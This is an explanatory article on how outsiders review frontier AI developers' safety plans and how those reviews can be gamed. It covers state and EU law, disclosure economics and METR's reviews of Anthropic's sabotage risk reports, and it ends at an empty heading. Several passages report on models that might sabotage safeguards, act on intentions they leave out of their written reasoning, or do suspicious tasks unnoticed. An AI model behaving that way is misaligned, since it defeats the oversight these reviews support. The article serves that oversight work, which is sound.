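# Public comment and expert review of AI safety plans, and how to protect them from gaming

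## What are AI safety plans, and who reviews them today?

An AI safety plan is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will keep the risks of its systems acceptable, or argues that it has already done so. Most plans concern the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and deal with rare but very large harms, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023. By 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

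Outsiders have few ways besides safety plans to judge whether a frontier model is safe. They can use the released product, but they cannot see the training, most of the internal tests, or the versions a developer keeps for its own staff. Regulators, investors and business customers therefore rely on the plans, and lawmakers have begun to require them. Whether a plan deserves to be relied on depends a good deal on who has checked it and how.

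### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets capability thresholds and pairs them with safeguards. A model that reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons must have a minimum set of protections, including automated filters, access controls and security controls (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The developer thus decides in advance what must be in place before it trains or releases a model of a given ability. Frameworks change quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. The February rewrite removed language implying that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.

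A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risks of its current systems. Anthropic now commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model that the company thinks could pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company is continuing to develop and deploy them. An early example is the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which assesses the danger that a model might act against the company's safeguards or later systems. Anthropic's policy at the time required a full argument about such risks only once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not, but it conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and it published the report anyway.

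A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer usually argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each safety case supports a specific approval. For example, *All the labs AI safety plans* (AISafety.info, 2025) reports that when a Google DeepMind model comes near one of the company's "critical capability levels", it can go on general release only if an internal council approves a safety case for it. Critics can also use the structure to find what would undermine the case. If the argument rests on the model's lack of ability, they can defeat it by showing that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

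### Four ways to check a plan

Public comment is criticism or advice that anyone may submit on a draft within a set period, before the author decides. It is common in government rulemaking, but AI developers' own plans mostly attract criticism only after publication. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy that readers had found unclear. One passage defined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and readers could not tell whether "doubling" referred to the rate of progress or to the productivity of researchers. The comments were useful, but by then the policy had been in effect for five weeks.

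External review is a written assessment of a plan by people outside the developer, usually chosen experts with access to some private material. For example, OpenAI sought external review when it launched its gpt-oss model, which anyone can download and modify. It had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

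Model testing differs from external review of a plan, although outsiders often do both. Testers measure what a system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Their results become evidence for a plan, but the testers need not judge whether that evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A compliance auditor checks only whether a company did what its policy or the law requires, so a company can pass while following a poor policy. Some writers use "audit" much more broadly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have deep access to confidential information, verify a developer's safety claims, and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Such an audit would include most of what external review does.

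### Who reviews what at the end of 2026

Most review happens inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and the board's safety committee. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to that already posed by competitors' models. Internal reviewers see more than any outsider does, but they answer to the organisation that wants to release the product. Many developers also document little of their internal review. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

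The outsiders that AI companies invite mostly test models. OpenAI has worked with METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and complex a task an AI system can complete on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and the security firm Irregular. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, and some also got versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's written reasoning, which may show signs of deception. Outside review of a whole plan is less common. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an independent third party must review a risk report only if the company has significantly redacted the public version and the model is "highly capable", a bar that Williams and Freund call very high. Separately, a third party audits each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments.

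Government institutes also take part, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI works with both. The UK institute has strong technical staff but no regulation to enforce, so its access depends on developers' cooperation.

Some outside critics review the plans without being invited. Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. These critics can publish what they like, but they work from public text. The scores show whether a framework contains a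 commitment, but not whether the company honours it. Other outside raters include AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an AI Safety Index.

### What the law requires

Three US states and the European Union now regulate safety plans. The table shows when the main duties begin and what outside checking each text requires.

| Law | Main duties begin | Risk documents that go to government | Outside check required |
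|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use of models, normally every three months | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same summaries; frameworks too, if a new state office makes a rule to that effect | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same summaries; a redacted audit report | Annual compliance audit |
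| EU code of practice, safety chapter | August 2025 | Full framework and a report on each model | Model testing by outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The state laws share core requirements. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and its use of third parties. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Although the developer must describe its approach, the section sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the use of third parties, and it does not assign any official to approve the framework. The closest thing to a rule on content is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements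 made in good faith. A developer therefore appears to comply if it candidly publishes a weak framework and follows it.

New York's final text is now law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and adds a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review reports of serious incidents but has no duty to review frameworks, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. These penalties make promises more credible, but they may also encourage vague ones. Most of the frameworks in the SaferAI study already relied on phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

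Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and on how well its internal controls work, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. However, the section under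 audit also bans misleading statements about risk, so an auditor could treat a badly supported safety claim as a violation. Nobody will know how auditors interpret that ban until the first audits, in 2028 or later.

None of the three states gives the public a chance to comment on a draft. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and by then the change may already be in force.

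Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

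Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must give the AI Office much more information than the American states receive. They submit the full framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, they must normally also submit a report that justifies in detail why its risks are acceptable, names the conditions under which that justification would fail, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This gives the office enough material to review the content, but the chapter does not require it to judge the company's argument, and a company can release a model without waiting for approval. The chapter also binds only the companies that sign it. Developers themselves assess each year whether their frameworks are adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment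 External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators must test a model unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Effective review therefore depends heavily on the office's capacity, and the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

In all four places, then, a developer can meet its duties without any outsider having judged whether its plan is adequate.

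### Why the developer's authorship is a problem

Developers write their own plans for a good reason, which is that nobody else knows the systems well enough. Reviewers are at a disadvantage because they lack this knowledge. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Even the best current practice reaches only the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose, where outsiders still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

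The company writing the plan also has an incentive to find low risk, because a finding of high risk can delay a product and oblige the company to buy expensive safeguards. One of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

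Finally, the developer usually picks the reviewer. OpenAI chooses its outside assessors, offers to pay them regardless of the result, and approves what they publish. Under the Illinois audit, the company chooses its auditor, and the EU code requires only that signatories explain their choice of evaluator. Anthropic has given its Trust a say in who reviews its risk reports, but says wider external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" in the meantime, and that committing to work with such organisations would help create them.

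Self-assessment can still be candid. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outside readers could not check that judgement because the report recording the weak tests was internal.

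## How can a review be gamed, and by whom?

Gaming a review means influencing it to get the verdict one wants without improving the plan or the argument. The developer has the most opportunity, because it writes the plan, holds the evidence and usually picks the reviewer. Other parties also have something to gain. Rivals benefit when a review delays a competitor's product or harms its reputation. Campaigners for stricter or looser rules gain attention and influence. Reviewers gain future work, continued access to companies and professional standing.

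### Moves at each stage

The table lists, in the order a review proceeds, one way each party could game it and what that party would gain. Some of these tactics have a long history in other fields, but in AI safety reviews most are still possible but undocumented.

| Stage | Developer | Rival | Campaigner | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Leaves out internal models, so that the riskiest system escapes review | Lobbies for tests its own model passes, to look safer by comparison | Demands coverage of its own cause, to win a platform for it | Keeps to easy questions, to save work and avoid mistakes |
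| Choice of reviewer | Tries several and keeps the kindest, to get a pass | Gets an ally appointed, to sway the verdict or learn secrets | Attacks unfriendly reviewers as biased, to get a friendlier panel | Earns a name for easy passes, to attract clients |
| Evidence shared | Shows only its best results, to make the plan look well supported | Publishes only a competitor's worst results, to win its customers | Spreads the single most striking example, to sway opinion | Does not press for awkward documents, to stay on good terms |
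| Timing | Sends documents just before launch, to leave little time for finding faults | Objects late, to delay a competing product | Releases criticism on launch day, to get coverage before any reply | Puts off a hard verdict, to avoid a quarrel |
| Comments | Recruits friendly commenters, to show support | Sends a flood of trivial points, to tie up the developer's staff | Sends many copies of one comment, some under false names, to make its view look widespread | Pads the review with minor points, to look thorough without giving offence |
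| Revision | Rewords a claim and leaves the system alone, to make a criticism go away | Presses for changes it has already made itself, to raise only its competitor's costs | Calls each correction an admission of guilt, to discredit the plan | Closes issues too readily, to reach agreement |
| Publication | Publishes passes and buries fails, to look safe | Leaks confidential findings, to embarrass the developer | Quotes the harshest line alone, to raise alarm or money | Softens the wording, to keep its access |

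*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of research on how sellers reveal quality, discusses public report cards that may have encouraged hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients. A hospital could raise its score this way without treating anyone better. When a report card covers only some aspects of quality, sellers may also invest in those and cut back on the rest. An AI developer could likewise prepare thoroughly for the biological weapons tests that a reviewer always runs and neglect a risk that the review doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

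A developer can find a lenient reviewer without bribing anyone. An American smog inspector known for passing dirty cars can attract more customers, and many local motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to catch such inspectors. Safety reviewers face a milder version of this incentive. Brundage and colleagues point out that even reviewers whose fee does not depend on the verdict may expect to lose future work or access if they are harsh.

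AI developers have already used selective evidence, though to win rankings rather than safety verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Some versions score higher by luck alone, so the best score of 27 tends to overstate how good the model is. The paper recommends publishing every score permanently and capping private testing, for example at three versions at a time.

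Several of the researchers behind that study worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and, as the paper discloses, submits its own models to the leaderboard. Cohere stood to gain from the criticism. But the paper drew on about two million comparisons involving 243 models, and that evidence deserves an answer regardless of who collected it. A review process that rejected all criticism from rivals would lose some of its best-informed critics.

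### When silence counts as bad news

A well-known result in economics suggests that suppressing bad reviews should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose four developers know exactly how safe their plans are and can prove it at no cost. If all four stay silent, readers treat every plan as average, so the developer with the best plan gains by publishing proof. Readers then know that the other three plans are worse on average, so the developer with the second-best plan gains by publishing too, and then the third. Only the developer with the worst plan stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that its plan is the worst. If safety reviews worked like this, no law would have to force developers to publish them.

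Dranove and Jin list eight conditions that the result needs, and AI safety fits several of them poorly. The developer must know the quality of its own product, but it often cannot be sure how dangerous a model is. Quality must lie on a single scale, whereas a plan can be strong on biological weapons and weak on loss of control. Disclosure must have no downside for the seller, but a full safety report may help competitors or attackers. When disclosure does have a downside, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile, so the sellers that stay silent include mediocre ones as well as bad ones.

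Readers must also draw the right conclusion when a plan leaves something out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety plans get very little such feedback, because a flawed plan may go years without causing a catastrophe.

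Requiring companies to publish everything they find may lead them to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer could similarly skip a test whose result it would have to report.

A requirement to publish some evidence also does little when the company chooses which evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw a hidden value and a number of imperfect clues to it. The sender wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. The sender could not forge clues but could choose which to show, up to a limit of one or three. The number of clues available ranged from that limit up to 50. Senders with few clues often hid the bad ones, while senders with many could usually show as many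 as allowed, all of them good.

Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but on average they still guessed too high. Their mistakes about hand-picked clues were about as large as their mistakes about missing ones, but picking did more damage overall because it was far more common. A rule requiring senders to fill every slot would therefore change little when the pool is large. The receivers also knew how many clues the sender had to choose from. Readers of safety plans usually lack this advantage, because developers rarely say how many tests they ran. A minority of senders avoided showing misleadingly good clues, so some developers may do the same, but readers have no easy way to tell which.

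Developers benefit most from secrecy when the default favours them. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company testing a product that can be withdrawn by a decision maker with a higher safety standard. The company gains from testing in secret only if the decision maker already leans towards keeping the product. Depending on how far their interests conflict, secret testing can leave both better off. The state laws and the EU code give AI developers such a default by letting them release a model without official approval.

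### How suppression and shopping change the odds

To illustrate how much a reader can lose when a review is gamed, suppose that 30% of plans are flawed, and that reviewers pass 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 700 are sound and 300 are flawed. If reviewers see all of them, they pass 630 sound plans and 90 flawed ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 12.5% (90 out of 720). They fail 70 sound plans and 210 flawed ones, so a fail raises it to 75% (210 out of 280).

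Now suppose that reviewers see only half the plans, chosen without regard to quality, and that developers suppress every fail. The plans with no disclosed result are the 500 that nobody reviewed, of which 150 are flawed, and the 140 that failed, of which 105 are flawed. A plan with no disclosed result therefore has a 40% chance of being flawed (255 out of 640), compared with 75% for a plan known to have failed. A developer with a failed plan does much better by staying silent, so the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom described breaks down. Suppression helps less as review becomes more common. The chance that a plan with no disclosed result is flawed would rise to 62% if reviewers saw nine plans in ten, and to 75% if they saw every plan. The 40% figure would be too low if developers with weak plans tended to avoid review.

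Reviewer shopping instead makes a pass less informative, even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose that every developer secretly consults three reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable review if it gets any. A sound plan almost always gets at least one pass. A flawed plan gets one 66% of the time, because all three reviewers catch the flaw only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A plan with a published pass then has a 22% chance of being flawed, but a reader who doesn't know about the other reviewers will still assume 12.5%. With ten reviewers the figure rises to 29%, and a pass is almost no evidence that the plan is sound. Dranove and Jin report the same result from research on credit ratings, where shopping can bias the published ratings even when each agency's own estimates are unbiased.

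The hidden verdicts can matter even more for an individual plan. If one reviewer passed it and two failed it, the chance of a flaw is 87.5%, but the public sees only the pass.

These figures assume that all reviewers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Real reviewers may read the same papers, use the same tests and depend on the same company for facts, so they may miss the same flaws. The table shows how this changes the chance of a flaw. In the middle column, one flawed plan in five has a flaw that no reviewer can see. Each reviewer separately passes one in eight of the other flawed plans, so each still passes 30% of flawed plans overall.

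| What the public sees | Independent errors | Some shared blind spots | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, from the only reviewer consulted | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One pass, picked from three reviews | 22% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Three passes, with all three reviews published | 1.6% | 11% | 12.5% |

When reviewers share blind spots, a developer gains less by shopping for a favorable reviewer, because a second opinion seldom differs from the first. An honest panel also loses most of its benefit. Three independent passes would be very strong evidence, but three passes from reviewers who think alike are only slightly better than one. A developer that knows where reviewers never look can also put its weakest arguments there.

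### What METR's 2025 pilot review could and could not catch

The first detailed outside review of an AI risk report illustrates these problems. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic treated the exercise as practice for reports that its policy might later require, and asked METR to criticise both the argument and the redactions.

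METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers had seen the unredacted report, an internal review and sample test data, and considered the redactions reasonable. They were less confident than Anthropic in some of its arguments. For example, Anthropic relied partly on the model's written reasoning to show that the model was not hiding bad intentions, while METR thought the model might act on such intentions without writing them down.

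The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions, including that training had not directly rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning poor evidence of safety. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

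That correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate itself and report what it found. METR had few ways to find out on its own. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked the review before publication, though it made no changes. When METR announced the review, it warned that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

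The warning is consistent with the general limits of such reviews. Brundage and colleagues count this one among the first audits at the lowest level of assurance on their scale, which can detect visible gaps and some honest errors but not intentional concealment. They expect the next level, with months of work and deeper access, to catch negligence and cherry-picked test results. Auditors could detect most concealment only at the third level, which the paper described in January 2026 as not yet feasible. The pilot is therefore useful evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument if the reader already trusts that Anthropic told the truth.

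Revising a report can also hide the reviewer's first verdict. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR says that Anthropic had dealt with many of its points, but the public could not compare the drafts to see whether the company had fixed its argument or only its wording. In 2026 METR began publishing its reviews of both the original and revised versions. It did this for the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and for a section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). Each pair includes an explanation of how the two reviews differ, so revising the report no longer hides the first verdict.

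### Deliberate gaming and honest bias

A developer that hides a bad test result is gaming the review. A reviewer who likes the developer's staff, hopes to work with them again and gives them the benefit of the doubt may be sincere, but can bias the verdict just as much. It can be hard to tell deliberate gaming from an honest error. METR's account treats Anthropic's first answer about training pressure as an honest mistake, but a company trying to conceal the problem could have given the same answer.

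METR has been unusually frank about this kind of pull on its own work. Early in 2026 it assessed the risk of AI agents running outside human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design, which let any company leave silently, as well as smaller judgements. The reviewers challenged redactions only when they had a fairly strong reason, and they sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies, and readers cannot tell how much they affected the report overall.

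Some safeguards work mainly against deliberate gaming. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine random samples of a company's logs and that employees have protected ways to report concealment. Neither would do much to correct a reviewer who is lenient in good faith. Declaring conflicts of interest also helps less than one might expect. Dranove and Jin cite research arguing that people do not discount biased advice enough, and that advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel free to exaggerate.

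Settling choices before anyone knows the result helps against both problems, because nobody has to judge motives. A public register could list each review when it starts, with the reviewer, the scope and a publication date. In the worked example, it would distinguish plans that nobody had reviewed, which had a 30% chance of a flaw, from plans with an unpublished verdict, which had a 75% chance. It would also reveal the two unpublished fails when only a pass had been published. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. This makes it harder for a developer to bargain over the criteria later, and harder for a friendly reviewer to relax them without noticing. Standard contracts would stop companies from looking for the auditor with the most lenient terms.

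The same paper proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This in effect applies Grossman and Milgrom's reading of silence to each request for evidence. The rule protects the public whether the company is hiding something or is just too cautious. It could also punish a company for keeping a real secret, so the paper pairs it with a fair way to settle disputes over access.

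A register would need a clear rule about when a review begins. Before the 2025 pilot officially began, a few METR staff had given Anthropic informal feedback on early drafts, as individuals. That was harmless and probably useful, but if informal readings don't count as reviews, a developer could sound out several experts and register only the one who seemed likely to approve.

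## How open should the review be?

A review's openness depends on five separate choices: who sees the plan, the evidence behind it, the comments on it, the developer's replies, and the reasoning behind the final verdict. A review can be open in some ways and closed in others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a full verdict on the report for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions remain mostly private. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues criticised a public argument but saw none of the internal documents behind it.

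### The case for publishing everything

Publishing the evidence matters most where experts have not agreed on how to measure a risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about humans losing control of AI, since there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its operators. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. In an established field, readers can trust a verdict because they trust the method behind it, but here they would have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis. Cotra works at METR, which relies on private access, though the essay gives personal views.

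Publication also brings in critics the developer would never have chosen. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies' frameworks only because all twelve were public. Such critics are especially useful when the usual reviewers tend to miss the same problems.

These benefits depend on someone reviewing the plans carefully. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single safety case, and most published plans will probably never get that much attention from uninvited readers. Full publication therefore can't replace a reviewer with a duty to read the plan, and its main use is to let other people check that reviewer.

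### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The risk of misuse is the reason for withholding material that has the clearest link to safety. An account of how testers got past a model's filters could help an attacker do the same. This justifies withholding the method but usually not the result, because the public can learn that testers defeated a safeguard, and how often, without learning how. Anthropic cited public safety for only one of the five passages it removed from the Opus 4.6 report.

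Security is a reason to limit the number of reviewers, because each one who holds a secret is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on itself. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

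Reviewers can reduce this risk considerably. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs. Staff use codenames for these models, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. Small groups may struggle to afford similar precautions, so requiring them could narrow the choice of reviewers.

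Most of the redactions that METR has described in detail removed trade secrets from the public version. Developers can also defend this secrecy on safety grounds, because details about training could speed up competitors, and faster progress would leave everyone less time to prepare. The argument is serious, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, and readers can't tell whether the company removed text for safety or for commercial reasons.

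Court records give some idea of what happens when an outsider decides what stays secret. In a copyright suit by authors against Anthropic, both sides asked the court to keep parts of the file secret. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing". The judge denied every pending request, then gave the parties another chance to limit their redactions to the essentials. The later order approves only the most recent redactions. Anthropic was among the parties that narrowed their requests, which suggests it had first asked for more secrecy than it needed. A safety reviewer who can only comment on redactions has much less influence than a judge.

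A developer can normally protect privacy with small cuts, such as removing names from interviews and publishing survey answers as totals. Anthropic did not cite privacy for any of the five redactions.

The remaining worry is that developers will publish less if critics punish them for candour. Barrett and colleagues feared that their own criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases. The case they reviewed was unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, which gave critics more to attack. According to a summary on PulseAugur, METR acknowledged in 2025 that disclosure could also lead AI developers to investigate less, as can happen with drug companies.

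The evidence on candour is mixed so far. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports after METR had publicly criticised earlier ones, and it later gave METR deeper access. But it also withheld most of the important evidence from METR's assessment in November 2026. Critics could reduce the penalty for candour by marking plans down for what they omit, so that a vague plan is not judged more favourably than a detailed one. Secrecy would also protect developers from criticism, but it would remove the benefit of candid plans.

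### Tiers of access

Most of these reasons apply much more to publishing something to the world than to showing it to a few trustworthy people. A tiered system therefore gives the public a redacted version and vetted reviewers a fuller one. The developer also states publicly what it withheld, so readers know how much they are relying on the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives different groups different levels of access to the company's risk reports. Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted one. In a formal external review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must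 withhold to obey the law or maintain its legal rights. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish their concerns, including any about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

Anthropic has since expanded reviewers' access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic presents this as a substitute for publishing information that is commercially sensitive or that attackers could use. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

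A tier can also include public bodies. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's 2025 proposal listed government bodies, external researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information too sensitive to publish. This lets elected officials or regulators check the reviewers without giving competitors the same information.

The public statement is the easiest part of the system to provide, but readers learn very little from a bare note that text is missing. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say what additional evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument. METR has tried several forms of statement. After its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed three things that METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them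 had affected METR's conclusions. For its early 2026 report on four companies, METR used a general statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. If such statements were standard, readers would notice when one was missing.

Describing a secret can reveal it. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. A reviewer may therefore have to describe a redaction vaguely, but can usually still say whether the verdict depends on the redacted material.

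### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic's policy is to ask external reviewers to apply four tests to its redactions without disclosing what the removed text contains. In early 2026, METR applied the tests to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report.

| Test | What the reviewer considers | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The general nature and extent of the redactions | Five passages, four removed to protect intellectual property and one for public safety |
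| Justification | Whether the public reasons are right | Largely yes, though one "intellectual property" passage was only commercially sensitive, and the public safety passage also concerned operational security |
| Balance | Whether Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably outweigh the public's interest in transparency | Publishing any of the passages would have cost Anthropic something without greatly improving public understanding, but it could have released part of one at little cost |
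| Materiality | Whether the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

This was a good result for Anthropic, and the reviewer had read every removed passage. But the tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR learned other relevant facts from private correspondence, and it did not assess whether each one belonged in the report.

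Some of those facts changed METR's opinion. It dropped one criticism after Anthropic explained why the new model refused fewer safety research tasks. It also learned that an automated scan of training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, although a basic human check found nothing especially worrying there. Anthropic admitted that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. The admission slightly eased METR's worry about that ability but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. The public knows about these exchanges only because METR mentioned them in its review.

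A report with no redactions can still rest on hidden evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment in that part of the February 2026 risk report. Yet the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey, and it only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A developer could therefore pass all four tests by leaving awkward evidence out of its report instead of redacting it. Reviewers could close this gap by adding a test for important evidence that the report omits, whether or not it marks the omission.

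The policy also leaves Anthropic to decide when redactions are serious enough to help trigger a mandatory review. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgement. Anthropic points out that many employees will see the full report and can object, which is a useful check but an internal one.

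### What six outsiders found from public material

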